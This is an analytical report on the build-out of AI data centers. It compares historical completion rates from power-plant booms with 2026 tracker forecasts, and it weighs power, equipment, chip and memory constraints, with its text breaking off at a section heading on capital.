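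| Owner | Projects | Operating at the end | Tabled or canceled | Operating, as a share of decided projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 440 | 187 | 56 | 77% |
| Independent companies | 1,467 | 338 | 376 | 47% |

The last column leaves out projects still in development or under construction. It probably makes both groups look more successful than they were, since some of the operating plants were already well advanced when the thirty months began. The difference between the groups is more informative than either group's figure. Utilities knew their own customers' demand and built to meet it, much as Google or Amazon builds for its own use. But regulators also let many utilities recover their costs from those customers, and no hyperscaler has that guarantee. Neoclouds and developers without tenants look more like the independent companies.

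Signed tenants are another advantage. The Vindicator's *Companies back off plans for adding power plants* explains that merchant gas plants were speculative, with owners betting that they could sell enough power at high enough prices. By contrast, most of the US data-center capacity under construction in the CBRE figures had a tenant. Some tenants can leave easily, as Anthropic can in West Virginia, but another company may then take the site, as happened with some of Microsoft's sites in 2025.

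Short construction times give only limited assurance that announced data centers will be built. GAO reported that the simplest gas plants took 6 to 9 months to build after approval and the more efficient ones 18 to 28 months. The first data-center building at Abilene took about 16 months, within the same overall range. Gas developers could build quickly and still dropped most of their plans, because a short construction time helps only projects that have started. Data centers also depend on new power plants and transmission lines, which take longer to build. Xie and colleagues put that time at 3 to 7 years, compared with 12 to 24 months for a large data center.

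The argument does weaken the comparison with coal, where a project was exposed to changes in cost and regulation for much longer.

### What the booms have in common

Ludwigson and colleagues describe an early-stage power project as an option to build. Permits and studies cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and many millions, a small fraction of the price of a plant, so a developer could start several projects and keep the best. Data-center developers do the same when they pay $100,000 for a grid study in Texas. When options are this cheap, most will expire unused, so a low completion rate among early requests is normal even in a healthy market.

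Within each boom, builders also needed the same suppliers and workers. Coal developers had 27 GW of plants that were permitted or further along and due in the three and a half years after June 2008, or 7.8 GW a year. The industry had averaged less than 1 GW a year since 1990, and Shuster doubted that it had enough skilled people to build eight times as fast. Each plant's schedule may have been reasonable on its own, but the companies could not all have met theirs. AI developers now compete with one another for turbines, transformers and chips, so adding up the capacity each plans to open by a given date will probably also overstate the total delivered by then.

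Relying on the same lenders is more dangerous than relying on the same suppliers because it can make many projects fail at once. Railway investors stopped paying for their shares within a few years of the peak, and power developers lost access to credit within months of Enron's collapse. Cash-rich companies would be less exposed to a similar shock, but many of the builders they rent from are borrowing heavily. Average completion rates from past booms hide this risk because they combine years when almost every started project went ahead with years when lenders stopped financing new ones.

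### Which completion rate carries over

The rates look much less contradictory when arranged by the stage at which counting began.

| What was counted | Time allowed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Coal capacity proposed in 2002 for completion by 2007 | About 5 years | 12% |
| Power-plant capacity requesting a connection, 2000–2019 | At least 5 years | 13% |
| US power plants proposed or added by the end of 2001, mostly gas | About 5 years | Roughly a third to a half |
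| Power-plant capacity with a signed connection agreement, 2000–2021 | At least 3 years | 42%, or about half of decided capacity |
| Railway miles authorized by Parliament, 1844–1847 | No limit | About two-thirds |
| US power plants expected in 2002 | Within the year | About three-quarters |
| US clean power expected in 2025 | Within the year | Just under 80% |

The last row comes from the Environmental Defense Fund, which found that 12.8 GW of the clean power expected in 2025 had been delayed. None of it had been canceled, and much of it was due in 2026.

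The 12% and 13% rates should not be applied to a list of AI data centers that already have land, tenants and construction crews, because they describe projects at a much earlier stage. The coal figure also reflects the decline of coal power. The rates can't safely be applied to a data-center queue either. Thirteen percent of the 474 GW in the Texas queue would be about 62 GW, but the historical rate doesn't show when that capacity would be built, and nobody knows whether data-center developers file more or fewer duplicate requests than power-plant developers did.

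For a data center with a signed grid agreement but no construction, a 50% chance of being built is a reasonable starting estimate if the developer is small and has no tenant. The estimate should be higher for a hyperscaler building for its own use, perhaps closer to the 77% for utilities. Both numbers rest on loose analogies, and facts about a site's power supply should quickly outweigh them.

The earlier delivery rate that best applies to data centers is the one for capacity due within the year, of which three-quarters to four-fifths arrived on time. It held in two periods more than twenty years apart, only one of which included a collapse in credit, and it reflects delays in equipment, construction and grid connection that data centers also face. It applies only to large groups of projects, since a single site can fall much further short, as Denton did in 2025. Most of the capacity that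 misses its date will probably arrive within another year, so a forecast that deducts it from one year should add much of it to the next.

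## The dispute over 2026: how trackers count projects and forecast completions

In the spring of 2026, headlines reported that half of the American data-center capacity planned for the year would be delayed or canceled. By comparison, only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity due within a year missed its date in the earlier power-plant cases. Knuhtsen and colleagues of SemiAnalysis traced the headlines to an April 1 Bloomberg story based on a list of announced projects. They argued that much of the capacity on the list was never going to open in 2026. The firm that keeps the list and its critics both expected more capacity to open in 2026 than in 2025, but they disagreed, mainly about which projects to count.

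### Where the 50% came from

The energy-research firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so Sightline predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open that year.

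Sightline also relied on the record for 2025, when 26% of 110 projects were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, expected 2026 to be harder because companies had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment. For a quarter of the projects due in 2026, developers had not disclosed how they would supply power.

Sightline was forecasting delays, but the headlines took the top of its range and added the word "canceled". Sightline had counted only nine canceled projects, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to beat 2025, a record year in which nearly 6 GW opened. However, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026), Wang said delays are often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

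Sightline's numbers are hard to reconcile. If 30–50% of the 16 GW were late, 8–11 GW would open on time. Only 5 GW was under construction, so the other 3–6 GW would have to come from projects that showed no sign of work in February and had ten months left. Sightline must have expected some very fast construction or assumed that its count of construction sites was incomplete.

Other estimates seemed to confirm the figure. In April, the *Financial Times* reported SynMax's finding that almost 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. Delfineo (2026), a news summary, adds that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, while PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* puts the share at 60%. Those projects are not necessarily behind schedule, because construction usually takes 12 to 18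 months and a project due in late 2027 could start as late as the second half of 2026.

Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarizes a paper written with Marex, a financial services company. The paper calls inflated or postponed capacity "bragawatts" and argues that prices for copper, transformers and electrical steel reflect what companies have announced rather than what they will deliver. The summary does not name the list of projects behind the 35-50% range, so the range may not be independent of other estimates.

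Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives a longer record, based on project data from Aterio. Historically, about 72% of the data centers scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. Goldman Sachs assumed the rate would be lower in the future, with about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years arriving on time.

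Some estimates address how much of the announced capacity companies will ever build. Zou and Taylor, the founders of Sightline (renamed Currence in June), wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced US capacity would never be built. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reports a lower estimate of the share that will be built but doesn't name its source.

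| Source | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | 30–50% | Capacity due worldwide in 2026 that will miss the year |
| SynMax, April | Almost 40% | US projects due in 2026 at risk of being over three months late |
| Oxford Smith School and Marex, April | 35–50% | Planned AI data centers behind schedule |
| Goldman Sachs, May | About 40% | US capacity due within a year that will not arrive on time |
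| Currence, June | About 50% | Announced US capacity that will never be built |
| EconoTimes, October | About 65% | Announced US capacity that may never be built |

These estimates confirm each other less independently than their similar percentages suggest. Half of a year's projects could open late even if developers eventually finished all of them. News reports also repeated old figures. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the February figures of 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW as a finding by Currence. The 5 GW figure was out of date by then because construction had continued for several months.

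In October, the *Financial Times* published another count, of at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during the year, according to a regulatory-data firm cited by iNews24. The count doesn't include the total number of projects, and a project that opens three months late counts the same as one that a county has rejected. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the midterm elections had put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk. Most of the capacity that politicians could still block is far from opening, so the estimate is not evidence about completions in 2026.

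### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline's list included projects that had no chance of opening in 2026 and missed many that were under construction.

Data City, the Texas campus with no visible work, is their best example of a project with no chance of opening in 2026. A tracker that accepted the announcement would count 300 MW as due in 2026 and then report it as late. Trackers can also confuse a first phase with a whole campus. Some public estimates had all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst's San Marcos campus opening in 2026, although Cloudburst had promised only 50 MW by then. SemiAnalysis puts most such early-stage projects in 2028 or later.

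On missing construction, they report that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than Sightline's 5 GW for themselves. The comparison may be unfair because Sightline's figure covers only projects due in 2026, while the hyperscalers' total may include later ones. Other figures support the objection, though. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. The investment bank Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to Asianet Newsable's *Data centre demand far outpaces supply amid AI acceleration*. Sightline's list leaves out sites of 50 MW or less and those announced before 2024, so it was bound to miss some of what opened.

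SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its forecasts as evidence that they are right, though a stable forecast can still be wrong. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. SemiAnalysis also says it correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW active at the end of 2026. But it wrote this in June, when the prediction could be checked only against CoreWeave's guidance, and CoreWeave exceeded that guidance by the end of September.

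The firms in the dispute all sell something related to their claims. Utilities, banks and energy companies pay Currence to score whether projects are real, so it benefits when they distrust announcements. SemiAnalysis sells a rival data-center model to technology companies and investors, and its article also argues that delays will not hurt equipment suppliers, whose shares many investors hold. SynMax markets its forecast as "a number you can defend in front of a board". Marex funded the Oxford research, employs one of its authors and trades the commodities it discusses. These interests don't all favor the same answer, and none of them shows that a figure is wrong. The best way to judge the forecasts is to compare them with the capacity that opened.

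### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the capacity under construction range from 5 GW to more than 47 GW. Some of this spread comes from different dates, but most comes from what each source counts. The table adds figures from FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026), a market commentary that appears to use later Sightline data; BloombergNEF, cited in Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026); SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026); and MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025).

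| Source | GW | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | About 5 | Sites over 50 MW, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 |
| FXStreet | 20.6 | Large projects announced since 2024, whatever their opening date |
| Arnold | Over 23 | IT capacity under construction worldwide |
| SynMax | Just under 35 | Projects with land cleared since April 2025 |
| MSCI | Over 47 | All new capacity under construction worldwide |

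Arnold's 23 GW is IT power, which would be about 28–32 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's usual ratios. SynMax starts counting when crews clear the land, months before anyone puts up steel. A total can also include a large campus's full planned capacity while crews are working on only one building.

Totals for operating capacity have the same problem. The broker CBRE counted 10.9 GW in the main US markets in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026), while Goldman Sachs's figures imply about 45 GW nationwide at the end of 2025. CBRE's figure covers a few established markets, but many of the largest AI campuses are elsewhere, in places such as Abilene and New Carlisle.

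Reported totals can fall while companies keep announcing projects. Sightline counted 190 GW announced since 2024 in its early 2026 report, and FXStreet gave 148 GW in September. The later figure may cover fewer countries or leave out projects that Sightline had dropped. FXStreet calculates that 8% of the 148 GW was running and treats this as a measure of failure, but much of the rest was not due until 2027 or later.

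### What opened in 2026

SynMax forecast that 14–16 GW would open in the United States in 2026. It reported that SemiAnalysis and the industrial-data company IIR Energy both expected 21 GW. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW in the first quarter and expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year, a total of 13.7 GW.

Goldman Sachs may have started from almost the same list as SemiAnalysis and IIR. Its 11.5 GW already includes a discount for delays. At the 60% rate it used for the next year, the undiscounted schedule would be:

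11.5 GW ÷ 0.6 ≈ 19 GW
19 GW + 2.2 GW from the first quarter ≈ 21 GW

If so, the forecasters agreed on what developers had scheduled and disagreed about how much of it would be late.

SynMax reached its lower figure by removing about 2 GW on land that crews had not cleared by July, and several more gigawatts that could open in 2026 only if they finished ahead of SynMax's median dates. That seems reasonable, because to reach 21 GW from Goldman Sachs's first-quarter count, builders would have to open about 2.1 GW a month for the rest of the year, almost three times the first quarter's pace. Reaching 14–16 GW would take 1.3–1.5 GW a month.

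Nobody has a full count for 2026 yet, but a lot of capacity opened at the largest sites. Based on Epoch AI's dated estimates and its late-November totals, IT power grew by about 410 MW at New Carlisle, 710 MW at Colossus 2 and 315 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta. Abilene added at least 410 MW. Together, the four sites added over 1.8 GW of IT power, or more than 2 GW of facility power.

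### What permits, satellites and heat can show

Trackers combine several kinds of evidence, each best suited to a different stage of a project. Permits and filings show what a developer plans, and equipment orders show that it has spent money. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. These orders would be among the best signs that a project is real, but outsiders rarely see them.

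Satellite images show what crews have built. Epoch AI uses free, frequent images from the Sentinel-2 satellite to date land clearing and roofs, then buys sharper ones to identify equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Most equipment is visible if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers are visible only if each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

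Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Its formula is:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that is:

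144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Most sites don't offer such a precise check. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its cooling model gave 77–118% of the reference value. It had adjusted the model using those same references, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI also found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 500 MW could therefore easily have between about 360 and 700 MW.

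Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not work on them.

Images from above also can't show how many chips are inside or whether they are running, which is why Epoch AI could overestimate Abilene's capacity by a factor of two in April. At some sites, SynMax and Epoch AI use drones with thermal cameras to detect the heat from working equipment. Elsewhere, SynMax forecasts when construction will end and assumes that the data center starts operating soon afterward. That is often true, but the Santa Clara buildings have stood finished for years without full power.

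In *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, SynMax describes its method as "purely observation-based", with no interviews or permit reviews. SemiAnalysis combines images with filings from thousands of local, state and utility websites. At Project Jupiter, images alone would have been misleading, because the buildings were going up normally. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the site to 2029 after reading federal filings on its gas pipeline. Filings are less useful for problems that a satellite could photograph, such as the missing chillers at Denton.

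### Which projects count as firm

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following.

| Requirement | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Secured land | A purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease, an exclusivity agreement or control through an affiliate |
| A defined source of power | A grid connection, or on-site generation that the developer has arranged to buy |
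| Approved permits | Construction approval, plus an air permit if the site will generate its own power |

They also consider it crucial that the developer has ordered equipment with long delivery times.

This test is better at predicting whether a project will be built than when it will open. Denton had land, power and permits and still finished about six months late. Project Jupiter arguably meets two of the three requirements, because it has land and has chosen its fuel cells, but it has no air permit for the plant and no gas to run it. Requiring all three would have excluded Jupiter from a forecast for 2027 or 2028.

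The three requirements also leave out tenants and financing. This omission matters most for neoclouds and new developers, such as Nscale in West Virginia.

Other trackers use different thresholds. Currence scores each project on eight factors. Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has started and it thinks they have a significant chance of being completed, which limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years. SynMax treats land clearing as the first reliable sign that a project is real, because a developer has to spend money to clear land.

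SynMax goes too far when it treats the land cleared since April 2025, enough for 35 GW, as a ceiling on what can open from 2025 through 2027. The total leaves out sites cleared earlier, such as Abilene, where work began in May 2024. A developer that cleared land in August 2026, after SynMax published the figure, could also open a building by the end of 2027. Still, Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027 looks very ambitious. The bank expects US builders to add about 50 GW in 2026 and 2027 combined, including 36.3 GW in 2027, but as of July the recently cleared land could hold only 35 GW.

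### SynMax's check of its own forecasts

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* provides the most useful test of these methods. It checks a list of projects from September 8, 2025, against what had opened by the end of June 2026. IIR Energy, SynMax's data partner, had listed 168 projects with 11 GW due by then. Only 5.5 GW of this opened on time.

Yet about 10 GW opened in total, because projects that IIR added to its database after September 8 contributed another 5.3 GW. A forecast that counted everything on the list would have been nearly right about the total, despite being wrong about half the listed capacity. Cutting the list by 50% for delays, without allowing for projects added later, would have produced a forecast of little more than half of what opened.

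Most of the missing projects must already have been under construction when the list was made, because the deadline was less than ten months away and even a fast data center usually takes about a year to build. IIR therefore missed sites that a satellite could have photographed at the time. SynMax says its weekly monitoring eventually picked up most of them, but doesn't say how many it had found by September 2025.

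SynMax also tested whether it could predict which projects would be late. For each project, it uses the fastest, average and slowest construction times of past projects to estimate the earliest, median and latest opening dates. If a developer's date is earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate, the project will almost certainly be late. The table shows how often SynMax correctly predicted a delay.

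| Developer's date compared with SynMax's estimates | Projects | GW | GW that were late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the earliest estimate | 12 | 2.2 | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median estimates | 39 | 3.3 | 79% | 106 days |
| Before the median estimate | 100 | 7.5 | 69% | 192 days |

The result for impossible dates is impressive, since only one of the 12 projects, a 30 MW site, opened on time. The 69% is less impressive, because predicting that every project would be late would have been correct for 50% of the capacity on the list.

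The figures are not fully consistent. The table's last row should be the sum of the two above it, 51 projects and 5.5 GW, but it lists 100 projects and 7.5 GW. If the rows are separate groups instead, they total 13 GW, more than the whole list. SynMax's text also puts the accuracy at the median date near 50%, while its table gives 69%. The 5.5 GW from the list and the 5.3 GW of additions total 10.8 GW, not 10, and rounding could explain only part of the difference.

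SynMax also graded its own forecasts, using one list that it chose and opening dates from its business partner. Other lists might have given better or worse results. The finding about unlisted projects is more credible than the accuracy scores, because it is awkward for IIR and does not depend on how SynMax groups its forecasts. It is also awkward for SynMax, which in July rejected the 21 GW forecast for 2026 partly because it saw no evidence that it was missing projects, even though its own check had shown how many a list can miss. The risk of missing projects was smaller by July, since any site due to open within six months should have been well under way.

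### How Epoch AI's forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and forecast the month for each. Its later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power at its usual ratios, show how accurate those forecasts were.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | Passed by late March |
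| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | Passed by mid-June |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March, borderline | About 0.76 GW in late November |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | Under 0.6 GW in late November |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July | Passed around November, on Epoch AI's estimate |

None of the five clearly passed 1 GW in the month Epoch AI had forecast. Three were up to about four months late, and two had not reached 1 GW by late November. Microsoft's site, which Epoch AI now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, may have fallen short because Epoch AI revised its estimate of the site's size rather than because construction was late.

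These five sites were well funded and already well under construction, and a careful tracker had picked them, so their delays suggest that slipping by a few months is normal even for the firmest projects. Such delays look worse when measured against a forecast month than against the end of the year. By July 2026, four of the five had apparently missed their forecast months and Abilene was about to miss its own, but three of the five will probably count as on time for 2026. Some of the disagreement between a 50% delay rate and a 25% one may come from using different deadlines.

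Epoch AI has also greatly expanded its coverage. The 13 sites it tracked in November 2025 had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, it covered 44% across 86 sites, and by December 3 an estimated 46%. The rise in its total over the year reflects sites added to the tracker as well as new construction, so it can't be used as a growth rate.

Unlike most trackers, Epoch AI can estimate how much it is missing, because it separately counts the chips that manufacturers have sold. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), that count is based on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and the chips sold by January needed over 10 GW. Sales figures don't show where the chips are, and some may be in storage, so Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its coverage is wide, at 30–79%. If its sites account for the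 same share of power as of computing, the world's AI data centers have between 19 and 50 GW of IT power, with a central estimate of about 33 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that the record for IT power at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.6 GW by May 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI projects for that date has only 2.3 GW. Sites it has not found could explain some of the gap. But a 4.6 GW site would probably already be under construction and hard to miss, so growth in the record is more likely to slow.

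### A forecast that corrects for both errors

A forecaster starting from a list of projects has to discount it for delays and then add the capacity it leaves out. ERCOT applies a similar discount to requests in the Texas queue. The example below uses Sightline's list of 16 GW due worldwide in 2026. The 80% and 15% are illustrative weights. The allowance for unlisted projects uses the ratio from SynMax's check, 5.3 GW unlisted for every 11 GW listed.

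Under construction: 5 GW × 80% = 4.0 GW
Announced only: 11 GW × 15% ≈ 1.7 GW
Unlisted projects: 16 GW × (5.3 ÷ 11) ≈ 7.7 GW
Total: about 13.4 GW

Without the unlisted projects, the forecast would be 5.7 GW, slightly less than Sightline counted in 2025. That would be a small decline in a year when construction was growing quickly.

The allowance for unlisted projects also affects the total more than the other weights do. Cutting the rate for projects under construction from 80% to 60% lowers the total by 1 GW, and doubling the rate for announced projects raises it by 1.7 GW, while halving the allowance lowers it by almost 4 GW. Yet public arguments about 2026 have mostly concerned delays, and few trackers publish an estimate of what their lists leave out.

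The worldwide total of 13.4 GW is only a demonstration. It combines SynMax's ratio, which comes from one American list, with Sightline's worldwide list, which leaves out smaller sites. The total is probably too low, since it is below SynMax's forecast for the United States alone. A list checked against satellite images every week should need a much smaller allowance than one compiled from press releases.

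Both corrections should depend on how far ahead the forecast is. Almost every project that can open within six months is already visible, so the allowance for unlisted projects should be small. Over two or three years, more of the listed projects will fail or slip, but companies will also build some they have not yet proposed. Goldman Sachs likewise expects unlisted projects to matter most in later years.

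### Long-range totals and electricity use

Forecasts of electricity use provide a check on totals for the end of the decade. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw would be:

1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 GW

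About half of that, 57 GW, would be growth. If data centers draw 70% of their capacity on average, that growth would require about 81 GW of new capacity, or 43% of the 190 GW that Sightline had listed as announced since 2024. If the IEA is right, more than half of the announced capacity will not be running by 2030, even if all the new capacity comes from Sightline's list.

Utilities expect far more growth than that. An analyst quoted by S&P Global said they were planning for about 700 TWh of new data-center demand within five years, or an average load of 80 GW. The analyst covers the Americas, so utilities there appear to be preparing for more growth than the IEA projects worldwide. Duplicate requests probably account for some of the difference.

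The IEA's projection could also be too low. Suppose American builders add 13.6 GW of capacity every year from 2026 through 2030, with no growth after Goldman Sachs's figure for 2026:

5 years × 13.6 GW × 70% ≈ 48 GW of average draw

That would leave only 9 GW of the IEA's projected growth for the rest of the world. So either US construction slows after 2026, or data centers use a smaller share of their capacity than they do now, or their global electricity use passes 1,000 TWh before 2030. The IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Goldman Sachs expects US additions to more than double in 2027, to 36.3 GW. If that happens, the IEA's figure for 2030 will almost certainly be too low.

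## Whether power, chips, capital or demand sets the limit

A data center needs power, a finished building, chips, money and a customer, and the scarcest of these limits how much capacity it can run. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would bring more capacity into operation soonest. In late 2026, the constraint is usually power for large new American campuses and financing for many neoclouds. Microsoft is waiting for other companies to finish the capacity it has rented. There is little sign that weak demand is holding back capacity due in the next year.

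Suppose a company has grid power for 300 MW, finished buildings for 200 MW and chips for 250 MW:

Capacity it can run = the smallest of 300, 200 and 250 = 200 MW

Another 100 MW of grid power would add no capacity, and another 100 MW of buildings would add only 50 MW, because the company would then run out of chips. Fixing one shortage therefore often adds less capacity than expected.

Which of these sets the limit also depends on how far ahead a company is planning. A company that wants more capacity within six months can do little except install chips faster in buildings that already have power. With three years, it can order transformers, and with six years or more, it can wait for new power plants and transmission lines.

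Comparing growth rates is a poor way to find the constraint, because data centers can grow faster than energy capacity for years by taking a larger share of it. A Stanford course page lists chip production as growing 45% a year and energy capacity 15%, and concludes that energy limits growth in the supply of computing to 15% a year. But Goldman Sachs expected American builders to add 13.7 GW of data-center capacity in 2026 to about 45 GW, an increase of 30%, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Data centers run short of power in particular places, where the local lines and substations are full.

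### Power and electrical equipment

A grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Transformers and turbines are also slow to arrive. The figures below for both come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The transformer figures are from a survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), and the turbine figure is cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026).

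| Equipment | Typical wait after ordering |
|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks |
| The largest transformers, which connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks |
| Gas turbines | About six years |
| Most other critical equipment | Over a year |

A single part can delay a whole transformer. Bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing, take about two years to arrive, according to Patel (2026) in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted lead times of three to five years for one manufacturer's bushings.

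A long wait delays a project only if the builder orders too late. Suppose a data center takes two years to build and needs its transformer in week 78. At the average wait, the builder has to order it almost a year before construction starts:

128 weeks − 78 weeks = 50 weeks

A hyperscaler can order power equipment before it has chosen a site, and many now buy transformers and switchgear (the equipment that routes and cuts off current) while still planning. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power. A developer with no tenant or loan usually can't risk ordering so early, so an equipment shortage can stop one builder while another stays on schedule.

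Wood Mackenzie put turbine orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60–70 GW. If 110 GW was the entire backlog and factories can make 60–70 GW a year, they would clear it in under two years, which doesn't fit a six-year wait. The 110 GW may be one year's new orders, in which case the backlog is still growing quickly. Either way, developers have started buying used turbines.

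The supply of electrical equipment is growing, but slowly. Hubbell, an equipment maker, reported that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment were up 80% since 2025, though higher prices may account for part of the increase (Penrod 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). A new factory takes two or three years to open. Hitachi Energy announced one in September 2025 and doesn't expect to start production there until 2028.

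### Whether experienced builders can get around the power shortage

Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that power and equipment are scarce but argue that the leading builders find ways around the shortages. Meta is paying the utility Entergy the full cost of building and running a power plant to supply it. Other builders generate their own power or buy land that already has a power connection. Builders get equipment by paying in advance for a place in the queue, using factory-built modules, or buying from Chinese manufacturers. xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan.

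Chinese transformers, gas engines and fuel cells add to the total supply, because they let builders open capacity that American factories and utilities could not have supplied in time. Paying to move up a queue doesn't add supply, because another buyer then waits longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues make a similar point when they explain that cancellations won't hurt equipment makers, since the manufacturer gives a departing buyer's place to the next one. The largest companies can therefore be right that power won't stop them, even while it limits how much the whole industry can build.

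Bypassing the grid can also replace one delay with another, as at Project Jupiter, or cost more, as at Abilene, where power was still a constraint and Crusoe paid to relieve it.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Analysts who call power the limit usually cite how long a grid connection takes, whereas SemiAnalysis asks whether hyperscalers' year-end capacity will fall short of its forecast. A seven-year wait in Northern Virginia has little effect on that total if Amazon can build in Indiana instead. Over the next year or so, SemiAnalysis is probably right about the hyperscalers, because they ordered their equipment long ago. Its argument is weaker for 2028 and later, when many more gigawatt campuses are due to open and will need turbines, engines and transformers from the same few suppliers.

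### Chips and memory

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest reported quarter. If customers had spent all of it on servers and networks at Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, they could have equipped about 4.5 GW:

$115.8 billion ÷ $26 billion per GW ≈ 4.5 GW a quarter

SynMax's forecast of 14–16 GW opening in the United States in 2026 equals 3.5–4 GW a quarter. The comparison with chip supply is rough because Nvidia sells other products and ships many chips abroad, other companies receive part of the $26 billion, and Google and Amazon also use their own chips. Still, chips and buildings seem to be delivered at broadly similar rates, so a large increase in either would soon be limited by a shortage of the other.

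Chipmakers are also short of parts. Intel said shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Intel mostly sells ordinary processors, so this is only indirect evidence about AI chips, but AI servers also contain those processors.

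Memory is probably the more serious shortage. Three companies make most of the world's supply, and the investment bank Jefferies said in May that scarcity had given them unprecedented power over prices (*AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026)). Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Millward reported that higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion (*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026)). That accounts for the whole increase, so the extra money may not have bought any extra capacity.

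Amazon is still getting large numbers of chips. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company installs a chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), which works out to about 2.25 million a year. Amazon also plans to sell its own Trainium chips for use outside its data centers from late 2027, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. It would be less likely to do that if it expected chips to be its tightest constraint, although Jassy said customers had asked for it.

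### Capital: the largest companies

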